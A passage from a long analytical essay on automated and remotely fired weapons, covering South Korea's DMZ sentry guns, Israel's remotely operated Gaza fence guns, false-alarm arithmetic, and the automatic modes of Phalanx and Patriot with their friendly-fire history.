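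The court held that East Germany would have been responsible as a state had it still existed, and that its leaders were also responsible as individuals. It relied on East Germany's own criminal code, which since 1968 had barred anyone who violated human rights from using a law or an order as an excuse. One judge, Loucaides, would also have called the killings crimes against humanity.

The court was less united about border guards. The same day, it also found no violation in the case of a former guard, but Pellonpää (2001), in *Case of K.-H. W. v. Germany*, dissented with one colleague. Both had voted to uphold the leaders' convictions. The case against the leaders is stronger still for an automatic device, because no guard at the fence could have chosen to miss.

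East Germany's prosecutors never charged the men who ordered the devices. The convictions came after the country ceased to exist, and they depended on the change of government and on records the old government had left behind.

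## South Korea's sentry guns at the Demilitarized Zone

About two decades after East Germany took down the SM-70, which relied on a wire to detect people, South Korean companies developed border guns with cameras, loudspeakers, software that picks out people, and a link to an operator. The companies designed them for the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), a strip about 240 kilometres long and 4 kilometres wide that has separated North and South Korea since the armistice of 1953. The boundary, called the Military Demarcation Line, runs down the middle. Despite the zone's name, both armies keep guard posts with machine guns inside it.

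Two guns come up often in discussions of autonomous weapons. Samsung Techwin, then the Samsung group's defence company, made the SGR-A1, which some sources call the SGR-1. DoDAAM, a smaller firm, made the Super aEgis II. At least one of these guns can shoot intruders on its own. There is no good evidence that either has ever done so, though writers often present them as robots that already do.

### From detection to firing

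The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2017) surveyed automated sentry guns and found only three models, the two Korean ones and an Israeli one. All three scan the ground with daylight and infrared cameras, and their software searches for human-sized shapes by their heat and movement. According to *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007), the SGR-A1's pattern recognition also distinguishes humans from animals.

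Published detection ranges vary. SecurityInformed, a trade site, lists the SGR-A1's range as 4 kilometres by day and 2 kilometres at night. *The South Korean Sentry* (2015), by Alexander Velez-Green, then a research intern at the Center for a New American Security, gives 3.2 kilometres (two miles) by day and 1.6 kilometres (one mile) at night. DoDAAM's specifications for its Super aEgis II, listed in Army Guide's *Super aEgis II Robot*, are 3 kilometres by day and 2.2 kilometres in total darkness. The DMZ is mountainous and thickly wooded, so the real distances must often be much shorter.

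Once the software finds a target, the gun turns to follow it. The Super aEgis II measures the distance with a laser and uses a gyroscope to correct its aim after recoil, according to *South Korea's autonomous robot gun turrets* in New Atlas, whose reporter saw the gun at a robot fair in 2010.

The guns can then challenge the person, which no mine can do. The SGR-A1 treats anyone who enters the DMZ as an enemy and uses voice recognition to check for an access code, according to Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*. This protects South Korean patrols, who know the code. A North Korean deserter does not, so his failure to give it is weak evidence that he is hostile. He can still surrender by dropping his weapon and raising his hands, which the gun recognises, according to Velez-Green. The Super aEgis II has a loudspeaker that can deliver warnings 3 kilometres away, according to StrategyPage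 (2020), a military news site.

The SGR-A1 carried a light machine gun with a range of 800 metres. Samsung's brochure, quoted in IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin’s latest*, also listed rubber bullets and a sound device strong enough to make intruders nauseous. SIPRI reported that each SGR-A1 needed at least two people, an operator and a commander. The Super aEgis II normally has a 12.7-millimetre heavy machine gun, and buyers can fit a 40-millimetre grenade launcher or small anti-aircraft missiles instead. In the Super aEgis II's most restrictive mode, an operator enters a password to unlock the gun and then gives a separate command to fire.

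Neither gun can distinguish a civilian from a soldier, according to SIPRI. The Super aEgis II can reportedly sense explosives under a person's outer clothing, and DoDAAM was working on software to recognise uniforms. Recognising uniforms would not distinguish a North Korean soldier who is deserting from one who is attacking, because both wear the same uniform.

### Trials, prices and customers

South Korea's first long trial of sentry guns, with Samsung as the main contractor, lasted a year and ended in autumn 2007. South Korea then halted its plan to replace guards along parts of the border because the sensors had failed to detect refugees and soldiers trying to cross, according to StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008). In July 2010 the army tried again, putting SGR-1 guns with a machine gun and a grenade launcher at one guard post. It planned to install them along the whole DMZ if the trial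 succeeded, according to Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010). The two guns cost $330,000, apparently in total, according to Yager's *South Korea Border Robots Ready to Kill* (2010).

Accounts differ on what happened next. Samsung told SecurityInformed that the guns had served successfully along the DMZ and in the Panama Canal Zone, and in 2015 Velez-Green cited reports that several were in operation. SIPRI concluded in 2017 that South Korea had already retired the SGR-A1 and had never fielded it in the DMZ, though the army had tried it out in Afghanistan and Iraq. Both accounts of the DMZ could be true if the guns stood just outside its southern boundary, where reporters said they were in 2010. But SIPRI's reasoning is weak. It assumed that the guns could not have been in the DMZ because the armistice prohibits weapons there, yet guard posts in the DMZ have had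 machine guns despite that rule.

DoDAAM was already exporting the Super aEgis II to the United Arab Emirates in 2010, according to New Atlas, and SIPRI also names Qatar as a buyer. Both countries reportedly use it to guard sites such as air bases, where almost everyone who approaches is likely to be a civilian or a member of the country's own forces.

### Can either gun fire unaided?

Accounts conflict over whether the SGR-A1 could fire without a human decision. In 2007 Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team that built it, said that a human should make "the ultimate decision about shooting". Velez-Green took this to imply that the robot could make that decision itself, and he listed academics and news outlets that said the gun had an autonomous mode. Samsung denied this, saying in 2007 that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 a spokesman said the robots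 "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures".

Yoo's remark is weak evidence, because an engineer might say the same about a gun with no autonomous mode. Velez-Green also argues that neither Samsung nor South Korea could have admitted to such a mode, given the bad press. That may be so, but they would also have denied it if the mode did not exist. Human Rights Watch (2012), which wants a ban on autonomous weapons and so had an incentive to present the gun as one, called it a "precursor" that fires if a human grants the command. SIPRI likewise reported that the gun could only alert an operator, who then took over. The SGR-A1 therefore probably required human confirmation in practice. It is unknown whether its software also contained an unused automatic mode.

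DoDAAM originally designed the Super aEgis II to carry out every step by itself, including firing, and its specifications list "Manual/Autonomous Firing with Safety". According to SIPRI, prospective buyers feared the gun would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. DoDAAM then offered three modes: human confirmation of each firing, operator supervision, and fully autonomous operation without supervision. The company said all its customers had chosen human confirmation.

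The maker said this about its customers roughly a decade ago. It is plausible, since armies worry about shooting their own people. But a buyer that changed its mind would only need to change a setting. StrategyPage reported in 2020 that DoDAAM could modify most of the safety features on request to allow automatic fire, and that it was unclear whether a gun in that mode had ever hit anyone.

### What stands on the border now

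Michael Bosack is a former deputy secretary of the United Nations Command commission that oversees the 1953 armistice. In *Monitoring Demilitarised Zones in the Age of Uncrewed and AI Systems* (2026), he reports that South Korea has already put two kinds of remotely controlled weapon in the DMZ, the KR-6 heavy machine gun and the KR-4 grenade launcher. Soldiers fire both from a distance, so neither is autonomous.

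South Korea has put AI into its surveillance cameras instead. In January 2024 its arms procurement agency announced a system that would distinguish people from wildlife, according to Daum's *South Korean military to integrate AI in frontline surveillance*. The army's 22nd Division switched on such a system a year later, as Defensemirror.com reported in *South Korea Unveils AI-Powered Surveillance System for Army Border Security* (2025). The agency told Janes, a defence publisher, that the new cameras produced fewer false alarms than the ageing equipment.

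The army is running short of soldiers to watch the screens and the fence. South Korea had about 560,000 troops on active duty in 2019 and 450,000 by July 2025, and it plans to cut the force at posts near the DMZ from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). One guard post that the army is rebuilding will have no soldiers in peacetime. Asia Economy's *Accelerated Restoration of Demolished GPs* describes a tower, due to be complete in 2029, with radar, cameras and laser sensors, backed by remotely controlled machine guns and grenade launchers.

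In October 2026 the army told parliament that it would change its troop-based guarding of the border and coast to an AI-based system and create brigades for the task (박, 2026, *육군 'GOP 경비여단' 창설 추진...군단별 DMZ경계작전 일원화*, Segye Ilbo). It also plans to make all its units AI-based by 2034 (이, 2026, *육군, 2034년까지 전 부대 지능형 전환… DMZ 지뢰 작전 공방에 갇힌 계룡대*). The army did not mention guns that fire autonomously in either announcement.

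Bosack describes a less reassuring long-term plan with three phases. South Korea first adds drones, ground robots and remote guns to the soldiers already there, then moves most of the soldiers to a control centre in the rear, and finally lets the systems operate autonomously, with people stepping in only when something goes wrong. The description covers both cameras and weapons, so it is unclear whether a gun would eventually fire without human approval.

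### Why most alarms would be false

A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong most of the time, if what it looks for is rare. Suppose that one in every 1,000 things that a border gun detects is an attacker. Suppose also that its software flags 99 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else, including deer, blowing branches, lost soldiers and defectors. These numbers are invented, and they are probably generous to the machine. Out of 100,000 detections, the results would be:

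| | Attackers | Everything else | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, which is about 9 per cent. The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which divides the probability of a correct alarm by the probability of any alarm:

(0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

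If the gun fired at every alarm without a human check, it would shoot at about ten harmless things for each attacker. Even if it caught every attacker, only 9.1 per cent of alarms would be real. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the software wrongly flagged one harmless thing in 1,000 instead of one in 100, about half the alarms would be real. For 99 per cent to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000.

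An operator provides a second test. If she also recognises 99 per cent of attackers and wrongly approves 1 per cent of harmless targets, she would approve about 98 of the 99 real alarms and about 10 of the 999 false ones, so roughly nine in ten of her shots would be at attackers. This assumes that her mistakes are independent of the machine's, which they often will not be, because she is looking at the same grainy thermal picture. She will also have dismissed about ten false alarms for every real one, which makes it harder to take the next one seriously.

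Nobody has published what proportion of the intruders detected at the DMZ are attackers, but it is surely low in peacetime. The Ministry of National Defense's *2020 Defence White Paper* counts 1,009 North Korean infiltrations in the 1960s and 94 in the 1990s. The DMZ has also become one of the largest nature reserves in the world, and StrategyPage notes that the intruder on an operator's screen is usually a four-legged animal.

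Closing an area to civilians does not by itself change this calculation, which depends on how many of the things the sensors detect are attackers and how often the software errs. Closure could improve the odds if it emptied the area, but at the DMZ the absence of people has let wildlife flourish. Closure does make mistakes less serious if nearly all the harmless things detected are animals, since most false alarms would then kill animals such as deer, which would not start a war.

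According to Velez-Green, Samsung had the SGR-A1 treat every person in the zone as hostile. This rule reduces the number of errors on paper, because flagging a defector no longer counts as a mistake, but it does not make the defector any more dangerous.

If half of all detections were attackers, as might happen during an invasion, the same software would be right 99 per cent of the time. So an automatic gun that would be reckless to use on an ordinary night could be quite accurate during a mass assault.

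### Velez-Green's case for deterrence

Velez-Green argues that a gun fixed to a border makes war less likely, whereas critics often argue that autonomous weapons make war more likely because they make it easier to start. Leaders start wars when they expect to gain from them, and a stronger defence lowers that expectation. Robots strengthen a defence because, unlike human guards, they do not get tired, frightened or demoralised. Guns that need human confirmation already help, but several simultaneous attacks could overwhelm an operator who is watching many guns, and even a split second spent on approval could let a sniper escape. A gun that an operator only supervised would respond at once. North Korea would then be less likely to break through towards Seoul, 35 miles from the border, and so less likely to attack.

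Velez-Green also argues that the guns pose little risk to innocent people. There are no civilians in the DMZ, he says, and most North Korean refugees leave through China, so it is reasonable to presume that anyone within range is a combatant. An operator could shut down a gun that made a mistake, either remotely or at the gun itself, though he concedes that this might come too late for the first victims. He would limit the argument to stationary guns with a limited range, on borders that civilians do not cross.

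He is right that fixed guns are poor tools of conquest, and his argument is strongest for a full-scale assault, when targets are plentiful and most are hostile. Speed matters much less against a lone intruder. By his own figures, the SGR-A1 can detect a person 3.2 kilometres away by day but hit them only within 800 metres. An intruder walking at 5 kilometres an hour would take almost half an hour to cover the distance between, or about ten minutes at night. That gives an operator ample time to look at the intruder, unless the intruder has used the trees and hills to get close unseen.

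There is also a tension in Velez-Green's argument, because deterrence depends on what the other side believes, yet he maintains that South Korea could never admit that its guns fire automatically. North Korea might suspect it anyway, but suspicion is a weak basis for the extra deterrence he expects beyond what guns with human confirmation already provide. His argument depends on that extra deterrence, and he offers no evidence of its size. It is hard to believe that a government willing to risk war with South Korea and the United States would be deterred because a machine gun fires without waiting for an operator.

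### Accidental shots and defectors

The risks of faster fire are easier to document. On the morning of 3 May 2020, four heavy machine-gun rounds from a North Korean post hit a South Korean one, and South Korean guards fired back 32 minutes later. United Nations Command (2020) investigated and found that both sides had broken the armistice, but it could not determine whether the North Koreans had fired on purpose. If the shots were accidental, a gun set to return fire immediately would have fired on the North Korean post before anyone had time to find that out.

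The episode also counts against relying on the technology. Yang reports in *Remote K-6 Did Not Operate During GP Response Fire* that a remotely controlled K-6 machine gun did not work when the South Koreans tried to return fire with it. StrategyPage identified the faulty gun as a Super aEgis II, but it also dated that gun's launch to 2015, five years after New Atlas saw it on display, so the Korean account is safer to rely on.

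Soldiers have also fired guns at the border by mistake. One fired four rounds from a KR-6 in January 2023, and soldiers fired single rounds from the ordinary, hand-operated version in April and May 2025 (Choi, 2025). After the shot in May, South Korea notified the North at once and saw no unusual activity. Velez-Green could fairly reply that people caused these accidents and that automation would prevent some of them.

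But automation adds failures of its own. Bosack warns of a "runaway gun", which keeps firing after the trigger is released until it runs out of ammunition or someone breaks the supply to it. A remote off switch would not stop it, and a post without soldiers would have nobody to intervene. The KR-6's calibre makes such a failure more dangerous. Velez-Green wanted border guns that could not strike deep into a neighbour's territory, and the SGR-A1's light machine gun roughly met that condition. Choi gives the KR-6's heavy machine gun a maximum range of 8,100 yards, nearly twice the width of the DMZ.

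Unlike the mobile robots that South Korea is also considering, a fixed gun cannot stray across the demarcation line, although its bullets can cross it. *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson* (Bahk, 2026) reports that the army chief proposed sending robots and drones on dangerous missions in the DMZ after a North Korean mine injured three South Korean soldiers in September 2026. Officials are studying how to do this safely because the machines could stray across the line.

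Defectors are the biggest problem for the claim that everyone in the DMZ is a combatant. Most North Koreans who flee go through China, but Bosack reports that people cross the DMZ often enough that any system there must be able to respond to them properly. According to StrategyPage, most crossings that guards detect involve North Koreans seeking asylum. North Korean soldiers also do manual labour in the DMZ, and an axe can look like a rifle on a thermal camera.

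South Korean troops currently respond to soldiers who cross the line with warning broadcasts and warning shots, according to Asia Economy. Both give the person a chance to stop or surrender, and both require someone to interpret what he does next. A gun that recognises only a dropped weapon and raised hands would handle the easiest case, but it would do much worse with a man who is running because his own side is shooting at him. An automatic gun on this border could kill people who had just escaped a dictatorship, much as East Germany's devices killed people trying to leave one.

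Bosack recommends that a person approve any use of force in a demilitarised zone and that only fixed sensors without weapons operate autonomously. South Korea could follow that rule in peacetime and still keep an operator-supervised mode for an invasion, which would preserve the most convincing part of Velez-Green's argument. Someone would then have to decide when the invasion had begun, probably during a crisis with soldiers on both sides moving towards the line, when an unnecessary burst of fire would do the most damage.

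## Israel's remotely fired guns on the Gaza fence

Unlike South Korea's sentry guns, which have no known victims, Israel's have killed people since at least December 2009, but a soldier in a control room fires every shot. The Israeli arms company Rafael makes the system and sells it as Sentry Tech. The army calls it Roeh-Yoreh, Hebrew for "sees, fires", and English-language newspapers have called it Spot and Strike or Spot and Shoot.

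Israel withdrew its soldiers and settlers from Gaza in September 2005. Before the withdrawal, Gabi Ashkenazi, the army's outgoing deputy chief of staff, said the army would lose the depth of territory in which it used to catch attackers. Defense Industry Daily's *Israel Deploying “See-Shoot” RWS Along Gaza* quotes him as wanting to gain time instead, through pictures sent instantly over a network, so that soldiers on the border would not be "sitting ducks". The Times of Israel's *Remote patrol* later reported that the army did not routinely send troops to the southern part of the fence, because a patrol that keeps to a schedule is easy to ambush. The army used cameras, sensors, remotely fired guns and unmanned vehicles there instead.

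Early press coverage made the guns sound more independent than they were. JTA's *Israel developing auto Gaza defenses* (2007) first described sensors that would shoot anything entering a 60-kilometre stretch of border, then explained that a distant operator would have to authorise the firing. Shachtman (2009) wrote of "automated kill zones" and Egozi, in *Automated border*, of "robotic snipers", but the guns they described were linked to an operations room. Defense Industry Daily noted that a human still had to activate and fire the gun "for now". There is no good public evidence that this has changed.

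### What the operator does and what the machine does

The first system was installed north of the Gaza Strip in early 2008, and the army planned more along the fence, according to Ynet's *IDF deploys new anti-terror system around Gaza* (2008). Operators could only watch at first and later received permission to fire, according to The National's *Israel paves the way for killing by remote control*.

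Haaretz's *Lethal joysticks* (2010), whose reporter visited the training base, gives the fullest account of the procedure. Each unmanned tower has a metal dome that opens at the press of a button to reveal a heavy machine gun. The operator usually sits several kilometres away. She aims the gun with a joystick, watches through a camera beside the barrel and hears the shots over an audio link.

The gun fired half-inch bullets, although Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* gives a smaller calibre, 7.62 millimetres. Defense Industry Daily gives a half-inch gun a range of 1 to 1.5 kilometres. The army enforced a closed strip up to 300 metres deep inside Gaza, according to The National, so the guns could hit people well beyond it. Haaretz reports that towers stood every few kilometres, while The National reports every few hundred metres. StrategyPage's *FemBots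 Roam The Desert* (2010) estimated that 16 or 17 towers would cover the whole border, which fits Haaretz's spacing.

Only women operated the guns, because the army was short of men for combat units. They were lookouts who already watched the border on screens, and they needed at least a year's experience in the area before taking a one-week course on the gun. A lookout gets to know one piece of land very well. At the Nahal Oz base, 700 metres from Gaza, the control rooms covered 40 square kilometres in ten sections, and each soldier scanned hers for four hours at a time, according to JTA.

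When a lookout saw someone suspicious, she used his gait and what he was carrying to judge whether he was a civilian. The soldiers called this step "incriminating". Her shift commander then looked at the screen and, if she agreed, alerted the operations room. The battalion commander or his deputy decided whether to fire, often after looking at the screen himself. A qualified soldier sat down at the gun's controls only after that decision. An officer in the neighbouring room controlled one of the gun's two safety catches. Haaretz reported that the whole procedure took less than two minutes. The commander could also have the dome opened as a threat, or order a shot near the person to scare him off.

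These guns count as remotely controlled because a person picks the target, aims and fires, rather than only approving a target that a machine has chosen and tracked. Before that, sensors register movement and, according to SIPRI, the software searches for human-sized shapes, as in the Korean guns. The equipment influences where a soldier looks, and anyone it flags seems suspicious before she has judged him. In fog the lookouts' cameras become useless and they switch to radar, according to Haaretz's *IDF's newest heroes* (2010). Radar can show that something is moving, but not whether a man is holding a rifle or a hoe.

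### How many people the guns have shot

The earliest killing the army is known to have acknowledged was in December 2009. Operators fired on four men who, the army said, were on their way to cross the northern part of the border. They killed two and wounded a third before directing a helicopter there, according to a Jerusalem Post report relayed by JMCC, a Palestinian media centre. The men were several hundred metres inside Gaza, according to The National. Around early 2010, lookouts saw four gunmen at a similar distance from the fence near Kissufim. Ynet's *Palestinians* reported three of them wounded, but the army had also used mortars and a helicopter, so the gun may not have caused the injuries.

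There is no reliable total for the number of people shot with these guns. In July 2010 Haaretz wrote that the operators had "apparently" shot several dozen people and that the army refused to give a figure. The National repeated the estimate, crediting Israeli media, so it is not a second count. The original estimate may also be a misunderstanding. Four months earlier Haaretz had reported that dozens of militants had been hit after lookouts identified them, which would include people killed by aircraft, tanks and infantry under the lookouts' direction.

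Human rights groups can record deaths near the fence, but they cannot easily tell which ones the remotely fired guns caused, because a bullet from a tower does much the same damage as one from a machine gun on an armoured vehicle. In *Remote-controlled killing*, a longer version of the article in The National, Cook (2010) could not establish whether the army had used the guns against demonstrators in the closed strip. The descriptions of the victims as gunmen or infiltrators also come from the army. They may be accurate, but outsiders cannot check them.

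People in Gaza farm up to the edge of the closed strip, whereas South Korea's border zone has almost no civilians. An Israeli official quoted by Defense Industry Daily nevertheless thought the strip made identification simple, because "nobody has any business approaching our border fence". Ynet's report on the Kissufim shooting also covered an incident near Beit Lahiya, in which Israeli fire killed one person and injured four. Palestinian sources did not know whether the victims were farmers or gunmen. Nothing suggests a tower gun fired those shots, but a lookout several kilometres away faces the same uncertainty.

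### 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas and other armed groups broke through the 64-kilometre fence in dozens of places, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. Early in the attack Hamas used drones to disable tower guns, according to an Israeli Army Radio report cited in Middle East Eye's *Israel to deploy automated weapons in occupied West Bank, report says*. The attackers also struck the cameras and communications that connected the fence to the control rooms.

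Some guns kept working, and *Courage Under Fire*, an article in the Israeli military magazine Israel Defense, describes lookouts firing them while directing troops and taking in wounded soldiers. But at Nahal Oz the attackers broke into the command centre and killed lookouts. The mother of one of the dead says in *Women Soldiers in War Rooms on the Gaza Front*, an oral history (Rotlevy, Harel and Daphna-Tekoah, 2024), that the post fell within a few hours.

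The army's General Staff later concluded that the fence had served its limited purpose of marking the border, delaying intruders and giving warning, as The Jerusalem Post's *Military begins installing new technology, infrastructure along Gaza border* reported in November 2026. But the army had come to assume that nobody could cross the fence, or that its forces could hit any group that tried, and it left only a few soldiers to face thousands of attackers. The investigators also found that Hamas had tested explosives along the fence beforehand, and that the army's Southern Command had not recognised this as preparation for an attack.

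The remote guns made that assumption easier to believe. For fifteen years their operators had dealt with lone infiltrators, who gave them time to respond. But the defence depended on its communications, and a working gun is useless if its operator loses the picture or control of the gun. The guns could also handle only a few targets at once. In 2010 each of the four battalion command centres along the border had one operator's seat. If that was still true in 2023, and each approval took two minutes, the four operators together could have dealt with about 120 targets an hour. A commander facing an invasion could have approved a whole group at once, but only four people would still have been firing.

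This supports Velez-Green's point that several simultaneous attacks can overwhelm an operator, and some readers will take it as an argument for guns that fire by themselves. Such a gun keeps firing when its link fails, but it would have done no better against a drone that hit the gun itself. Attackers also took hostages back into Gaza through the same gaps, and a gun that fires at human shapes near a fence would have fired at the hostages too.

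### Guns on the West Bank and along the yellow line

Israel extended the use of remote guns after the attack. In late 2024 Army Radio reported that the army would put dozens of Roeh-Yoreh systems at settlement entrances and other control points in the West Bank, and that production had begun, according to Middle East Eye. The army already had a different remote-controlled gun above a refugee camp there, which fired tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. In the Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022), a shopkeeper in the camp said people no longer opened their windows or doors.

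The front in Gaza has moved from the old fence to the yellow line, a boundary inside the Strip. Israeli troops have held the territory behind it since the ceasefire of October 2025, and Ynet reported on 1 December 2026 that the army had finished a ditch and embankment along its southern section. At the old fence, engineers are strengthening gates and adding defences against low-flying drones. The Jerusalem Post's list of five upgrades there does not include guns.

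The nearest thing to a claim that the guns fire without an operator concerns guns mounted on cranes. Mohanna and Bigot (2026), in *Automatic machineguns on cranes threaten death from above for Gazans*, describe residents who avoid rooftops and open ground because of them. The word "automatic" is weak evidence that no one is operating the guns, since an automatic machine gun ordinarily keeps firing while someone holds the trigger. The residents are afraid either way, because a person on a roof cannot tell whether a soldier or a program is aiming at him.

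### Does a person at a screen provide a real check?

The case for the operator is strongest in comparison with a device such as the SM-70, which fired at whatever touched its wire. An operator can see a child and hold fire, and her commander can order a warning shot. Nobody is shooting at her, so she doesn't need to fire first. A commenter on Schneier's *Robotic Guns* (2007), a blog post by a security expert, pointed out that a remotely controlled mine could discriminate between people just as well. The benefit comes from the person watching rather than the type of weapon. The commenter added that a forgotten mine can still kill farmers twenty years after a war, while someone will probably find a forgotten machine gun.

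Critics fear that distance makes killing too easy. In 2010 Philip Alston, the United Nations' investigator of unlawful killings, warned of a "PlayStation mentality to killing", according to The National. A 20-year-old operator on the base called the work "very alluring", but said it was not simple to take up a joystick and kill. The colonel in charge of the school told Haaretz that he did not want the soldiers to feel it was like a game, and the course included two days with a psychological adviser. This suggests that the operators took killing seriously, though they could still mistake a tool for a weapon.

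A more serious weakness is that the checks are not independent. Several people must agree before the gun fires, but they all look at the same picture, which in 2010 was black and white. The officer who explained the procedure to Haaretz called the lookout "the authority" on identification. If she says that the man is holding a weapon, a commander who has spent less time watching that field has little reason to overrule her, so requiring four approvals may add little to the lookout's own judgment.

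Even good cameras cannot show whether someone is a lawful target. Human Rights Watch's *Remote Control Death* (2009) reported that the sensors on Israel's armed drones could distinguish adults from children from a great height. Yet Israel opened its campaign of December 2008 by using drones in a strike on a police graduation ceremony, killing at least forty cadets. The army had debated beforehand whether to attack the ceremony. The important question was whether police cadets were lawful targets.

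Haaretz also reported that every soldier who had taken the course had managed to shoot when ordered to. The colonel offered this as reassurance about training, but it does not show whether the decisions to shoot were sound, because commanders make those before the soldier fires. Better evidence would be how often commanders refused permission and how many of the people shot turned out to be unarmed. The army would not even say how many people the guns had shot.

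The quality of the check also depends on the rule the soldier applies. In June 2026 officers in Gaza said the commander of the Gaza Division had earlier told them that any adult who crossed the yellow line was a target (The Yeshiva World, *IDF Officers Warn of Dangerous Shift in Gaza Open-Fire Regulations*, 2026). They complained that they now had to try to arrest people instead of shooting them (Green Shaulov, *Officers say Gaza firing rules softened near ceasefire line*, 2026). The army denied any change. Under the earlier rule the officers described, a soldier had to establish only that a person was an adult and over the line, which software could do nearly as well. An arrest rule requires the soldier to watch what the person does next.

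In August 2026 lookouts also complained that Hamas fighters approached the line every day and that troops waited too long for authorisation to fire, according to Israel National News' *Gaza lookouts warn of October 7 echoes as Hamas tests IDF response* (2026). They have good reason to worry, since Hamas killed or abducted many of the lookouts at Nahal Oz on 7 October 2023. But if commanders respond by approving whole categories of target in advance, the soldier at the joystick will decide little more than whether someone has crossed a line.

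## Phalanx, Patriot and the new anti-drone guns

Getting permission to fire on the Gaza fence could take almost two minutes, but a ship's crew facing an incoming missile has only seconds. That is why navies and air defence units stopped approving every shot. Their guns and missile batteries stay where they are placed, on a deck or beside a base, and fire at missiles, rockets, aircraft and drones. When they hit the wrong target, they usually kill the crews of friendly aircraft or the passengers of an airliner.

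In the Second World War, gunners still tracked enemy aircraft through their sights by hand. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the international relations scholars Bode and Watts argue that human control began to weaken when supersonic aircraft and better missiles arrived. In 1967, Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying Soviet missiles. The United States then developed Phalanx, the best-known close-in weapon system.

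### How many seconds there are

A missile flying just above the waves at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, is hidden from a ship's radar by the curve of the earth until it is roughly 25 kilometres away. The ship then has about 83 seconds before the missile hits, so a two-minute approval procedure like the one in Gaza would finish too late.

The last line of defence has much less time. Suppose a gun can hit the missile from 1.5 kilometres away and must destroy it before it comes within 500 metres, because wreckage from any closer would still strike the ship. At 300 metres a second, the missile crosses that kilometre in 3.3 seconds. The gun fires 75 rounds a second, so it can fire about 250 rounds in that time. If an operator needs two seconds to look at the screen and press a button, there is time for only about 100. A missile flying at 700 metres a second would cross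 the same kilometre in 1.4 seconds, before the operator could press the button.

These are round numbers, and they don't account for the obvious remedy of approving the shot before the missile comes into range. If the radar picks up the slower missile at 5 kilometres, the operator has almost 12 seconds to do so. That might be enough for one missile on a quiet day, but not for several at once or for one that appears late.

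Ballistic missiles take longer to arrive. Slides from a course published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to four minutes for one Iraqi missile and six to seven for another. But the radar needs part of that time to find the missile, and a person can't work out by hand where and when to intercept it.

### Phalanx

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that the US Navy first installed in 1980, on the carrier *Coral Sea*. Its radar searches the sky around the ship. When it detects something, the computer uses the object's course and speed to evaluate whether it is a threat. If it is, the gun tracks it, fires at up to 4,500 rounds a minute, and checks whether it has destroyed the target. According to GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, a Pentagon page, the gun also stops firing automatically. The magazine holds 1,550 rounds, enough for about 20 seconds of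 firing.

The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a fact file, says that Phalanx can do all of this autonomously. An operator supervises it in automatic mode. Its target profile describes how an object moves, so a friendly jet on the wrong course can also match it. Since 1999, a newer version has had a camera and control stations that let operators look at a target before the gun engages it. The camera also lets the gun fire at drones, helicopters and small boats with people aboard.

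Official descriptions can leave it unclear who decides to fire. In 2014 a British defence minister told Parliament that with Phalanx "a human is required to authorise weapons release". Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a later submission to Parliament, states that the gun in automatic mode engages missiles without immediate human supervision. Both statements can be true if turning on the automatic mode counts as authorising whatever the gun then fires at. But most people would take the minister to mean that someone approves each shot.

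The US Army uses a land version of Phalanx against rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs, according to *Last line of defense* by RTX, the manufacturer. Its rounds destroy themselves in the air so that fewer fall on people living nearby. An incoming mortar bomb is a good target for an automatic gun because nobody is aboard, it is a military objective by nature, and it cannot surrender. The main danger is to aircraft in the same airspace.

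### Patriot's automatic and semi-automatic modes

Patriot, an American missile battery, protects a much larger area than Phalanx. It has to distinguish aircraft from ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. In semi-automatic mode a person must confirm each engagement, and in automatic mode operators supervise the system.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the history of the system's automatic mode. Engineers adapted the mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot operates lower down, among friendly and civilian aircraft. Early studies found that its software handled ambiguous cases badly, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984 it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

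During the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched Patriot to automatic to engage Iraqi Scud missiles, and the Army was delighted with the results. It claimed to have destroyed 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel, while a congressional inquiry put the figure below 9 per cent, according to Bode and Watts. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper against relying on the automatic mode, but the Army cut training and put less experienced crews in charge. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army conceded that officers had trained for twelve years mainly on ballistic missiles, and that their skills in tracking other aircraft had "atrophied".

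### The Intruder, 1996

On 4 June 1996 the Japanese destroyer *Yuugiri* was practising with its Phalanx guns west of Hawaii, firing at a target towed by an American A-6E Intruder. One of the guns hit the Intruder instead. Both aviators ejected, and the destroyer's crew rescued them.

People first blamed a mechanical failure. The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reports that the Japanese Defense Agency's investigation found two human errors: the gunnery officer ordered fire before anyone had contacted the plane to confirm its position, and the captain failed to notice the mistake. The gun's automatic functions made that mistake hard to recover from. An aircraft coming towards the ship fits the gun's target profile about as well as the target behind it, so the crew's safety depended mainly on the timing of the order.

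The time the officer had depends on the length of the tow cable. American officials said it was about 2.5 miles long and a Japanese official said 100 metres, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. At the Intruder's speed of 340 knots, the target would have been about 23 seconds behind the plane on the longer cable and little more than half a second behind on the shorter one. If the Japanese figure is right, the exercise was reckless regardless of who gave the order.

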